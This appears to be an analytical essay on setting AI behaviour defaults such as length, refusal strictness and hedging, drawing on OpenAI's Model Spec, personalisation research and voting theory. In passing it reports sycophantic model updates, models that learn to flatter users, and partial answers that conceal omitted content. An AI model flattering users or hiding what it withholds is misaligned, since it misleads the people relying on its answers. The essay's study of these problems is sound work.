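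It can sometimes be hard to tell which rules are about taste. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI deleted sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz thinks these were never matters of style and that OpenAI should have given them more authority.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Setting dials by accuracy and harm gives the company a lot of power. The company has to decide how bad a misuse is and how much an honest user loses from a refusal, and there is no neutral way to do so. OpenAI accepts that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves value judgements that intelligence alone can't settle.

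The company's interests can also distort the result. One of the goals in the October 2025 Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A harmful answer may end up in the news, but a refusal that wastes an honest user's time almost never does. Suppose one sender in 1,000 intends harm, and each misuse does harm worth 500 times an answer's value to an honest user. The model should answer, because the benefit to the other 999 senders outweighs the harm. If the company counts bad publicity as another 1,000 times that value, the model will refuse, and the 999 honest users will lose out because the company wants to protect its reputation.

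This objection is much weaker against accurate confidence. A company that gives an answer with a well-tested confidence figure of 80% lets the user decide how much risk to take. It would be making that decision itself if it set a high threshold and withheld the answer.

OpenAI has tried to limit paternalism within the rules. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. The October 2026 version, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". When a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

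OpenAI's other reply is that people can contest published rules. Users can check whether a refusal is intended or a mistake, and the company has to make changes openly. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the limits would be left to the model, and people would have no way to debate them.

Publishing the Model Spec makes criticism easier, as Mowshowitz's comparison of the old and new versions shows, but critics can't change anything unless OpenAI agrees. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz complained that whoever controls the top level of the hierarchy can change the other rules. The October 2025 version partly prevents this, because the most basic rules can come only from the Model Spec itself and no message to the model can override them. But OpenAI still writes the Model Spec, and it omits the estimates of misuse and harm behind each refusal, so outsiders can dispute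 a rule more easily than the reasoning that produced it.

### Asking the public

OpenAI has also asked people what the defaults should be. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, whose views "directly informed some modifications". The company acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

In another exercise in August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review 5 to 20 prompts each. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. The researchers then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and expressing uncertainty. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism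 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some of them in its published rules, put off others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It didn't check the final wording with the participants in the consultation.

The method suits some dials better than others. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt can say which they would like to receive without having to consider everyone else who might send that prompt. OpenAI gives the example of political persuasion, where a message that is harmless in one conversation could be used to manipulate people if millions were produced. This is a good reason not to let the rankings decide refusals, but it also gives the company a reason to overrule the public on the questions where they disagree most.

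OpenAI adds that a proposal is less likely to succeed the higher up the hierarchy it applies. Public opinion therefore has the most influence over defaults that users can change and the least over rules that nobody can override. A consultation about hard rules would have to give participants the estimates of misuse and harm and ask them the question the company faces, which is what single policy to apply to all senders. Participants might still disagree about the answer.

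OpenAI concluded that no single default would satisfy everyone on some of the issues that divided participants. It suggested that future work could produce several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values.

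## The case for giving each user a different setting

The user at 9 can get long answers while the user at 2 gets short ones. A country, by contrast, can have only one school-leaving age, so people who disagree about it need a vote or some other way to choose one. If a developer can easily vary answer length, a shared default of 4 leaves ten of the eleven users worse off than they need to be, and nobody benefits from their loss.

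Letting users pick their own settings also avoids most of the problems with choosing a shared one. The developer doesn't have to compare one person's loss with another's, and users have no reason to exaggerate their preferences, because each gets the setting they ask for.

This argument works for answer length, tone and formatting, which are matters of taste. It doesn't extend to refusal strictness, which should depend on potential harm, or to the model's stated confidence, which should depend on its accuracy.

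### Two defaults instead of one

With one default, the lowest possible total distance for the eleven users is 29, at setting 4. Suppose the developer instead gives 3 to the seven users with ideals from 1 to 5, and 9 to the other four. The distances add up to 7 in the first group and 3 in the second, so the total falls to 10. Adding more settings saves much less:

| Number of settings | Best settings | Total distance |
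| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 29 |
| 2 | 3 and 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 2, 5 and 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 7 and 9 | 5 |
| 8 | Every user's ideal | 0 |

(Other settings can also produce some of these totals.) So when users form two clusters, as they do here, a very short menu provides most of the benefit.

Two of the eleven users would still have preferred a 4, because the user at 4 is now one step from their ideal and the user at 5 is two steps away instead of one. But if the developer keeps 4 as the default and lets people switch to 3 or 9, nobody loses, and the total is 8 if switching takes no effort. This meets the strict standard that no change should make anyone worse off, which ruled out every change to a single default between 1 and 10.

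Personalisation reduces the total loss much less if users already correct the model themselves. When each override adds 1 to the loss and everyone overrides whenever it is worthwhile, the best single default leaves a total loss of 9, and defaults of 3 and 9 reduce it only to 7. Personalisation therefore matters most for people who would otherwise leave a bad default unchanged.

### How often guesses need to be right

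Those people are also the ones whose settings the developer has to guess, and wrong guesses are expensive. If the developer gives 9 to the seven users who want shorter answers and 3 to the four who want longer ones, the total distance is 66. When each guess is right with probability $p$, the expected total is

$$10p + 66(1-p) = 66 - 56p$$

This is less than 29 when $p$ is above 37/56, or about 66%. On average, a right guess brings a user 1.7 steps closer to their ideal than the shared default would, while a wrong one takes them 3.4 steps further away. The developer therefore needs about two right guesses for every wrong one. If loss is squared distance, wrong guesses weigh even more heavily, and seven guesses in nine must be right for two defaults to beat the best shared one.

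A system can score fairly well on accuracy without learning anything. If it gave everyone a 3, it would put seven of the eleven users (64%) in the right group. But the total distance would be 30, slightly worse than with a shared default of 4.

A developer with unreliable guesses can use less extreme settings:

| Guesses that are right | Total with 3 and 9 | Total with 3 and 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
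| 100% | 10 | 14 |
| 80% | 21.2 | 21.6 |
| 70% | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| 60% | 32.4 | 29.2 |

With settings of 3 and 7, guesses need to be right only about 61% of the time to beat the shared default. The developer can also leave a user at 4 until it has good evidence about what they want. A new user has no history, so even a company that personalises heavily needs a shared default.

### Controls and menus

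The simplest form of personalisation is a control that the user sets. OpenAI added several to ChatGPT after a year of trouble with its shared tone. It withdrew one update in 2025 for being sycophantic (too flattering and too ready to agree), and later made GPT-5 warmer because users found it cold, according to ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025). Users had complained about both tones, so another change to the shared tone would probably have displeased some of them.

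In December 2025 OpenAI let users choose more, less or default for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, 2025). These controls are close to dials in the sense used here. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that answers should stay just as long and complete when a user lowers the warmth, so that changing one dial doesn't move another. None of the four controls sets answer length, hedging or refusal strictness.

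ChatGPT also has a short menu of styles, and Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, found in October that it still offered a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Efficient gives short, plain answers, so a user who wants a 2 can pick it, but no style is an obvious choice for someone who wants a 9. That user can write a custom instruction instead. In July OpenAI raised the limit on these from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for paying and education users.

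A menu choice doesn't fully determine what the user gets. OpenAI warns that a saved memory may weaken or override the chosen style if the two conflict. For example, someone who picks Quirky may still get serious answers because ChatGPT has stored a preference for them. Since June, ChatGPT has been able to update its memories automatically, so the user may never have written down the conflicting preference. The chosen style also doesn't apply to every email, post or piece of code the user requests, and it doesn't change the safety rules.

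Anthropic originally offered three styles, Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and Claude could also generate custom styles from a sample of the user's writing (Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style*). Anthropic has since decided to remove all three and turn custom styles into skills, which are sets of instructions that a user can switch on. The converted styles are off until the user enables them (Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*), so a person who carefully set up a custom style may end up back at the shared default. Anthropic still offers a menu in its coding tool, Claude Code, which has a "Concise" output style.

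Even one setting per person may be too few. Someone might want short answers at work and long ones when studying for an exam. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes instructions that apply to a user's whole account and others that apply only within one project. With separate projects for work and study, this person could get the length they want in each without asking every time.

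### Defaults for groups

A developer can also give different defaults to different groups, based on something it already knows about them. *Incorporating Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection* (Goda and Manchester, 2010) studies a large non-profit employer that did this when it introduced a new pension in 2002. The old plan paid retired employees an income based on a formula, and the new one paid contributions into an investment account for each employee. Existing employees could choose between the plans once and couldn't change their minds later. If they didn't choose, the employer moved those under 45 to the new plan and kept everyone else in the old one.

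Goda and Manchester compared employees just below the age limit of 45 with those just above it, and estimated that the default for the younger group raised their chance of ending up in the new plan by about 60 percentage points.

They then simulated how much each plan would be worth to employees of different ages. Contributions for a young employee have decades to grow, and a young employee is more likely to leave the firm before retiring. The simulation took both investment risk and the chance of leaving into account. For employees with a moderate dislike of risk, the best age limit was 47, close to the one that the employer had picked:

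| Default | Employees in the wrong plan (of 925) | Their average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old plan for everyone | 462 | 41.8% |
| New plan for everyone | 463 | 34.0% |
| New plan below 47, old plan above | 6 | 3.6% |

Age works so well here partly because the simulation assumes that everyone dislikes risk equally, which makes employees of the same age very similar. When Goda and Manchester let attitudes to risk vary at random, the age-based default put 12% of employees in the wrong plan, with an average loss of 14%. If everyone disliked risk strongly enough, the old plan would be best at every age and two defaults would be unnecessary.

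Even 12% is far better than one half. If a developer could sort the eleven users with 88% accuracy, defaults of 3 and 9 would leave a total distance of about 17. But age directly affects how much a pension is worth, and a chatbot company may not know anything about its users that is as closely related to the answer length they want.

Companies set different defaults for groups with clearly different needs. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) explain that Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans and off for organisations, which may have confidential work to protect.

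Settings for smaller groups can fit people better, but the developer has less data about each group. Park, Liu and Kong (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A single model trained on everyone's feedback is biased because it ignores differences between people, while separate models vary more by chance because each learns from less feedback.

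Suppose a group's best setting is one step from the whole population's, and individual reports within the group have a standard deviation of four steps. Using the population's setting for this group produces a squared error of 1. Estimating the group's own setting from $n$ reports produces an expected squared error of $16/n$, which is smaller when $n$ is more than 16. A large company could easily collect that many reports for a country or a profession, but perhaps not for one person. Park and colleagues therefore propose methods that cluster similar people or learn features that everyone's reward models share.

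The business that deploys a model can also set a default for its own users. Anthropic's *Organization preferences in Claude for Government* describes instructions that accompany every message from an organisation's users, such as a rule to write formal English without contractions, slang or emojis. Each organisation's users therefore share one default. This suits a business that wants its staff to write the same way, and the business probably knows more about their work than the developer does. But the business may choose a default that suits its managers, so employees with different needs still benefit from being able to override it.

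### Settings inferred from past chats

A model can instead infer what a user wants from what they have said before. This helps people who never open a settings menu or don't know what "warmth: less" would look like. OpenAI took a step towards this when it changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. Axios reported that the new model could draw on past chats, uploaded files and a connected Gmail account, and that Plus and Pro subscribers on the web would get the extra personalisation first. OpenAI also added "memory sources", which show users some of the context behind a personalised answer.

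A further upgrade in June made ChatGPT better at following users' preferences. It scored 71.3% on this in OpenAI's internal tests, up from 55.3% in 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 66% that the eleven users need, because when ChatGPT fails to follow a preference, it may just use its ordinary default. That does much less harm than giving long answers to someone who wants short ones.

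Users want different settings partly because they ask different questions. In October OpenAI introduced a feature that lets GPT-6 choose between plain text, diagrams, comparisons and interactive tools to suit the question. If the eleven users want different lengths mainly because some ask for recipes and others ask for business plans, a model could satisfy most of them by fitting the length to the request, without knowing anything about the user.

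### Privacy and unequal treatment

The most common objection to personalisation is that it requires the company to keep information about its users. Axios pointed out that not everyone wants a chatbot with a persistent memory, and that connecting other services to it puts more personal or work information at risk. A person who wants shorter answers might reasonably think that getting them doesn't justify letting a company read their email.

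Such objections are harder to dismiss because privacy settings also have defaults. In September, OpenAI changed the default for newly connected health data so that ChatGPT can use it when relevant without asking each time, except for sensitive actions. The company's reason was that more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen to allow this. The majority's choice is a weak argument for the change, because the minority who wanted ChatGPT to ask may lose more than the majority gains from skipping a question.

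A company can personalise answer length without a detailed profile by storing a number from 0 to 10 that the user chose. Controls like this avoid most of the privacy problem, and companies can also limit what they infer. For example, Anthropic keeps topics such as health and beliefs out of Claude's memory unless the user turns them on, and ChatGPT users can delete memories or turn memory off.

Critics also object that personalisation treats people unequally. Under the pension rule, two employees with the same job and salary could end up in different plans because one was 44 and the other 45. A chatbot could do something similar without anyone noticing. For example, if two tenants ask how to end a tenancy, it might leave out the deposit deadlines for the one whose past messages were short. If people with less education tend to write shorter messages, the chatbot would tend to tell them less.

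A defender of personalisation can reply that a shared default is equal only in a narrow sense, since everyone gets a 4 even if one user wants exactly that and another wants a setting six steps away. That is a good reply when users want different things, but it doesn't apply to the second tenant, who needed the deadlines as much as the first and never asked for less information. Giving everyone the same controls is fairer, because people then get different answers only if they choose to. Even so, people don't benefit equally if the controls work better for paying users, as ChatGPT's longer custom instructions do.

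### Agreement, auditing and a common reference point

A model that adapts to its users might also learn to agree with them. Someone who reacts badly to criticism could end up with a model that praises their every plan, and someone with strong political views could stop seeing opposing arguments. Each of them might rate the model highly, so the company's data would make personalisation look successful.

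The usual reply is to separate style from substance, for example by letting a user ask for a warmer tone but not for flattering facts. OpenAI attempts this with its rule that personalisation must not override truthfulness. The separation isn't perfect, because tone affects how people read the rest of an answer. Komando argues that a compliment in the first line makes people read the criticism after it too kindly. But users who know they are easily flattered can use a control to turn the warmth down, while a system that infers what they enjoy is more likely to turn it up.

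Personalised behaviour is also harder to audit. If every user gets the same settings, an outside researcher can send the model 1,000 questions and learn roughly how it treats everyone. ChatGPT's seven styles and four three-way controls already allow 567 combinations. Testing them all with the same questions would take 567,000 answers, which is feasible for an automated test. But custom instructions and memories can contain almost anything, so nobody can test every version that users get.

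Users can't fully check their own version either. In a note reproduced by Devicebase, OpenAI acknowledges that memory sources may not show every factor behind an answer. A company could make audits easier by storing what it infers about a user as a few visible settings, such as "length: 3", which users could correct and researchers could test. This would lose some detail, but that detail may not matter much for a setting like answer length.

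Finally, some people value a model that behaves the same way for everyone. A teacher can warn a class about a chatbot's mistake, and a journalist can report how it answers a question about an election, only if other people would get much the same answer. Personalisation makes that less likely. Sharing a chat doesn't solve the problem, because OpenAI leaves the memory sources out of the shared copy. This protects the sender's privacy, but the reader can't tell whether the answer was personalised for the sender.

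A company can personalise some answers and not others. In April OpenAI introduced "Fast answers", which respond to common factual questions without using memory or past chats, though users can ask for personalised answers every time. ChatGPT's temporary chats also ignore memory and custom instructions by default, so two people who got different answers can each ask again in a temporary chat and compare the results without personalisation.

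## Do preferences about model behaviour have one peak on one scale?

The case for the median user's setting rests on Black's theorem, which assumes that every user's preference has one peak on the same scale. Without that assumption, majorities can contradict each other. Suppose three users rank short, medium and long answers as follows:

| User | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
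| A | Short | Medium | Long |
| B | Medium | Long | Short |
| C | Long | Short | Medium |

A and C prefer short to medium, A and B prefer medium to long, and B and C prefer long to short. So each length loses to another by two votes to one. This cycle arises because user C likes both ends of the scale more than the middle, which gives C's preference two peaks. The median first choice is medium, but most of these users prefer short answers to medium ones.

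A developer who tests two of the lengths and then tests the winner against the third will always end up with the length tested last. Reordering the lengths on the dial can't make everyone's preferences single-peaked, because a single-peaked preference over three options never ranks the middle one last, and here each length is somebody's last choice.

A few users like C are enough to make the median lose a majority vote. Suppose two of the eleven users, the one at 1 and one of those at 2, are programmers who want bare code and whose second choice is a full tutorial at 9. Then 9 beats the median, 4, by six votes to five. But 2 beats 9 by six to five, and 4 beats 2, so a company choosing among these three settings faces a cycle in which each setting loses to another. With only one such programmer, 4 would still beat 9 by six to five.

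### Length: the person or the request?

The same person may want a 2 for one question and an 8 for the next. According to *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), the reference answers researchers use to mark responses average fewer than 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) on some sets of questions. This shows how short a sufficient answer can be, but not what people like to read. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), one participant wanted a longer "getting to know each other" period, while another thought a basic problem didn't need so many turns. Part of that difference may have been personal, since they were different people.

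Following the same people through several conversations gives better evidence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, other things being equal. This effect was stronger when the user's message was longer and when the topic was controversial.

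Chen and colleagues then separated differences between people from differences between one person's conversations. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings spread, the average effect of length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people and another 0.17 between conversations. If both follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people rate shorter answers higher on average, but shorter answers do better in about 17% of conversations. So people do seem to differ in their taste for length, but one person's taste varies just as much from conversation to conversation.

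These figures show whether people preferred longer answers, but they don't show each person's ideal length. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, so someone whose ideal is 200 words and someone whose ideal is 2,000 would both have preferred the longer ones.

Some researchers expect more stability. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes preferences about tone and reasoning style as often stable across tasks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built four simulated users from television characters and gave each 14 preferences about how an assistant should deal with them. Of the 56 preferences, 18 differed between work and personal life. But the researchers filled in some preferences themselves where the scripts offered no evidence, so the proportion may not hold for real people. Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LikeBench*, allow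 for both stable and changing preferences. Each of their simulated users has a preferred answer length but judges each answer by how the user is engaging at that moment.

A developer can remove some of the variation by defining the scale relative to the request. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), people rate length from 1 to 5 relative to what the prompt leads them to expect. On that scale, someone can want a 3 both for a historical date and for a business plan. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that the same person may want different answers when exploring casually and when making a critical decision. Some variation will therefore remain, because the two requests could have identical wording.

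If the dial sets a fixed length instead, a user can have two peaks overall even though their preference for each request has only one. Suppose half of a user's requests call for a 1 and half for a 9. The user's average loss then depends on how loss grows with distance:

| Loss from each answer | Average at 1 | Average at 5 | Average at 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance | 32 | 16 | 32 |
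| Distance | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Square root of distance | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |

A middle setting can be worse for users overall than both extremes only if later steps away from a user's preferred setting add less loss than earlier ones. This happens when users have a limit beyond which an answer is useless to them. A developer can avoid this problem by finding the median preference separately for each type of request.

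The same problem affects personal settings. *BenchPreS* (2026) found that models tend to apply stored preferences regardless of context. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite included 88% of decision-critical items without a stored preference for short answers and 70% with one. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share fell from 96% to 89%. Both models cut optional details more heavily than critical ones, but if a user asks for brevity while checking football scores, a later answer about their tenancy could still leave out a deadline.

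The length people like may also differ from the length that helps them most. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge whether an AI model's answers to reasoning questions were correct. Participants had an estimated 54% chance of noticing a wrong answer if it was medium length, 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. The sample was small and even the longest answer had only 150 words, so the best length could easily be different in other settings. The experiment found a peak in accuracy but didn't measure which length participants preferred.

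### Refusal: whether and how

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 480 people in the United States that people care about how a model refuses. A single scale of refusal strictness, from answering everything to answering nothing, doesn't capture that preference.

Each participant used four mock chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two neutral questions, and the researchers assigned a harmless motive to one and a harmful motive to the other. For example, a person asking how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. For one group of participants, the chatbots fully answered the questions with harmless motives and refused those with harmful motives. For the other group, they did the reverse.

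Participants saw four kinds of refusal, one on each chatbot, and rated every reply on seven-point scales. This produced 3,840 evaluations. The table shows how many points each kind of refusal scored above or below a full answer:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
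| Refusal with an offer of related information | −2.74 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance, which means giving general information without the details that someone could act on, reduced satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The kind of reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the reply, while the user's motive explained 0.04%.

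Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with harmful motives react worse to a correct refusal than people with harmless motives do to a mistaken one, but their regression doesn't support this for satisfaction. Harmless requests received refusals only in one group and harmful requests only in the other, so the design can't separate the effect of the motive from the effect of the group, and only the combined effects are meaningful. Compared with a full answer to a harmless request, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.94 points when the motive was harmless and 3.28 when it was harmful. Partial compliance lowered it by 1.56 and 1.58 points, respectively. The kind of refusal therefore mattered much more than the motive.

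However, the participants were only playing a part, so someone pretending to destroy evidence had nothing at stake when the chatbot refused to help. The researchers also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in role.

The partially compliant replies in this study were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that they left anything out. Participants still rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, presumably because they didn't notice the omission. A developer who followed these ratings would reward a model for hiding its refusals.

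A model can give a partial answer and tell the user that it is partial, as OpenAI's GPT-5 does. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse. One of them, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused the same question when its wording was more suspicious. GPT-5 also learned to give general guidance without the dangerous details. In reply to the fireworks question, it says which details it won't provide, then suggests safety standards and offers to draft a checklist.

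In the second stage of this training, an answer's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.27. A flat refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1. A partial answer that scores 0.5 and 1 gets 0.5, the highest of the three, so the model learns to give the partial answer.

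Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to refuse with a new version that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one more helpful in 30%.

So refusal strictness combines at least two choices: which requests the model won't answer in full, and what it writes when it doesn't. A developer can change the second without the first. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method meant to do this by making refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. The developer can then decide which requests to refuse based on the risk of misuse, and choose between a short refusal and a longer one with alternatives based on users' preferences.

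Even with a fixed boundary, some users may have two peaks. A security researcher might want full technical details most, an immediate refusal second and a vague answer last, because a vague answer takes time to read and they would still have to look elsewhere. The experiment can't show how common this is, because each participant saw the four refusals in reply to four different questions and never ranked them for the same request.

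### Hedging: amount and wording

There is less evidence on hedging. Chen and colleagues counted cautionary phrases such as "be careful" and "seek professional advice" in each answer. An increase of one standard deviation in their number changed ratings by 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Phrases such as "as an AI language model" and "I cannot provide" lowered ratings by 2.14 points.

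The average effect of caution can be near zero even when people care how cautious an answer is. Suppose someone rates an answer 60 with no caveats, 70 with one, and 60 with two. The straight line that best fits these ratings is flat, even though they clearly peak at one caveat. The average could also be near zero because some people like caution and others dislike it, but Chen and colleagues found no clear sign of such differences.

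They also counted mostly safety warnings, not expressions of doubt. "I'm not sure about the date" shows the reader which claim to check, whereas "consult a professional" could appear in almost any answer. A user might want many specific doubts and no general disclaimers. If one setting controlled both, this user couldn't say whether they wanted more hedging or less. Preferences are more likely to have a single peak if the setting controls only specific doubts.

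### Several dials at once

Even if every dial has single peaks, the median on each one can lose a vote when users compare whole combinations of settings. Suppose three users have these ideals:

| User | Length | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 9 |

The median is 5 on both dials. Assume that each user's loss is the straight-line distance from their ideal on a graph of the two dials. The median combination matches A's and B's ideals on one dial and is 4 steps off on the other, so each has a loss of 4. If both dials move to 3, A and B are 2 steps off on each dial, and their loss falls to about 2.83. Both prefer this setting, so the median combination loses by two votes to one.

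The new combination isn't stable either. A and C prefer to raise hedging from 3 back to 5 and leave length at 3. B and C then prefer to raise length to 5, which restores the original combination. A majority supported each of the three changes.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when no combination beats all the others, as is usually the case with two or more dials, some chain of majority votes leads from any combination to any other, including one that everybody dislikes. McKelvey assumed preferences based on straight-line distance, and Norman Schofield extended the result to a wider class of preferences in 1978. Economists and political scientists call it the McKelvey–Schofield theorem.

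A company that replaces its model whenever a new version wins a head-to-head test could follow such a chain without noticing. Most users would prefer each version to the last, but users as a whole could end up worse off than at the start. But the theorem shows only that such a chain exists. To follow it, the company would have to build the right versions in the right order, which is unlikely to happen by accident if the chain is long.

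In the example, testing one setting at a time avoids cycles. With hedging fixed, a length of 5 wins every vote on length, and with length fixed, one level of hedging wins every vote on hedging. But the result is stable only because users never vote on changing both settings at once, and two of the three would vote for such a change.

Testing settings separately works less well when one setting affects another. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of health chatbots, nearly all participants answered the model's clarifying questions in the first round. In a second round, where the model's responses were longer, only 1 of 10 participants answered the questions directly. Participants said they hadn't always noticed the questions or thought them essential. A developer who found the ideal number of questions using short responses would have to measure it again after making the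 responses longer.

Few users may be happy with every default setting, even if many are happy with each one. If half of users are content with each of five settings, and contentment with each is independent of the others, only $0.5^5$, or about 3%, are content with all five. If 80% are content with each setting, the share rises to about 33%. These shares could be higher if users who are content with one setting are more likely to be content with the others. In the first case, the share would reach 50% if the same half of users were content with every setting.

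### How often single peaks occur

Researchers can check rankings for single peaks directly. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, did this for AI benchmarks, with measures such as accuracy and speed in the role of voters and AI models in the role of options. They looked for a way to line up the models so that every measure's ranking had one peak. Their main data came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and they tried 83 sets of models. The table gives the results with three measures:

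| Measures | Single-peaked | Consistent majorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

Single peaks were almost universal when the measures assessed much the same thing, and much rarer when they assessed different things. The same may be true of users' preferences about response length. Single peaks are likely if everyone judges length by reading time, but less likely if some users are pasting code, others are learning a subject and others are checking a decision.

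Majorities were often consistent even without single peaks. Gordienko and colleagues tested another collection of 80 datasets for three conditions, including single-peakedness, and only four datasets met any of them. But majorities were fully consistent on 40 of the 80, and one model still beat all the others on another 21. So even if some users' preferences have two peaks, one setting may still win a majority.

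This evidence is only suggestive for chatbots, because it comes from measures of accuracy and speed rather than from people's preferences. The test was also easier to pass than one for a setting like answer length would be, because Gordienko and colleagues could arrange the models in any order that worked, whereas medium answers have to come between short and long ones.

### An experiment with users

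An experiment with a few hundred users could settle the question for answer length. Each person would bring several real requests, including quick factual questions, coding tasks and important decisions. For each request, the researchers would generate five answers of different lengths but with the same tone and hedging, and the person would choose between every pair, making ten choices per request.

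Of the 120 possible rankings of five lengths, 16 are single-peaked, so a random ranking would pass the test about 13% of the time. A much higher rate would be good evidence for single peaks. The researchers would also need to have people repeat some choices a few weeks later to see how often they contradict themselves. Someone who makes each choice correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting all ten pairs right, so an apparent second peak may just be a mistake.

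A developer would most need to know whether the median length beats each of the other four in a majority vote. It could win even if a sizeable minority of people had two peaks. If the median won for each type of request but differed greatly between types, the developer should set a separate default for each type. If each person's peak stayed at about the same length across their requests, one personal setting would be enough.

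For refusals, participants would rank several ways of declining the same request, all of which openly state what they leave out. For hedging, the researchers would vary the number of caveats separately from their wording. They could then combine dials to see whether changing one changes the preferred setting on another. Two dials with three settings each give nine combinations and 36 pairs, which one person could compare in one sitting. Five dials would give 243 combinations and 29,403 pairs, so the researchers would have to test the dials two at a time.

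## Do users change the defaults they are given?

If all eleven users start at a default of 9 and nobody changes it, the total distance from their ideals is 46 steps. If each user can switch at a loss of 1 and does so whenever it helps, the total loss is 9. The harm done by a badly chosen default therefore depends on how many people change it. Economists have measured this most thoroughly in pensions, and there is some evidence from thermostats, search engines and AI products.

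### Pensions

When American employers automatically enrol new staff in a 401(k), about three quarters of participants at first keep both the default savings rate and the default investments, according to earlier studies that Carroll and colleagues cite. Automatic enrolment can also raise participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points.

Some of the three quarters who kept the default may not have wanted it. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees automatically in its retirement savings plan in April 1998. The default was to save 3% of pay in a money market fund, a very cautious investment. A substantial fraction of the new participants kept that combination, but very few employees hired earlier had chosen it. It wasn't an obviously good choice, since after a year's service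 the company added 50 cents to each dollar saved, up to 6% of pay, and people saving 3% got only half of the available match. Madrian and Shea think some employees never got round to changing the default and many others took it as investment advice from the company.

Another way to find out what people want is to remove the default. Carroll and colleagues studied a large financial services company that had done this unintentionally. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the pension. The company treated a missing form as a refusal, but it didn't publicise this. Only about 5% of employees failed to return the form, which came in a packet alongside forms that the law required, and the human resources department reminded people who forgot. The company then switched to a telephone system because it was more convenient to run. New employees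 got a number to call if they wanted to join, so the default was to stay out.

Carroll and colleagues compared 2,231 employees hired from January to July 1997, who had to choose, with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998, who didn't:

| Time since joining the company | Lead in enrolment for those who had to choose |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 28 points (69% and 41%) |
| 24 months | 17 points |
| 42 months | 5 points |

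Most of the gap closed as employees in the second group called to enroll. This suggests that many of them had wanted to join but had put it off, in some cases for years. The first group was saving an average of 4.8% of pay after nine months, and the second group took more than 33 months to reach that level. Carroll and colleagues found no sign that the deadline made people's choices more haphazard.

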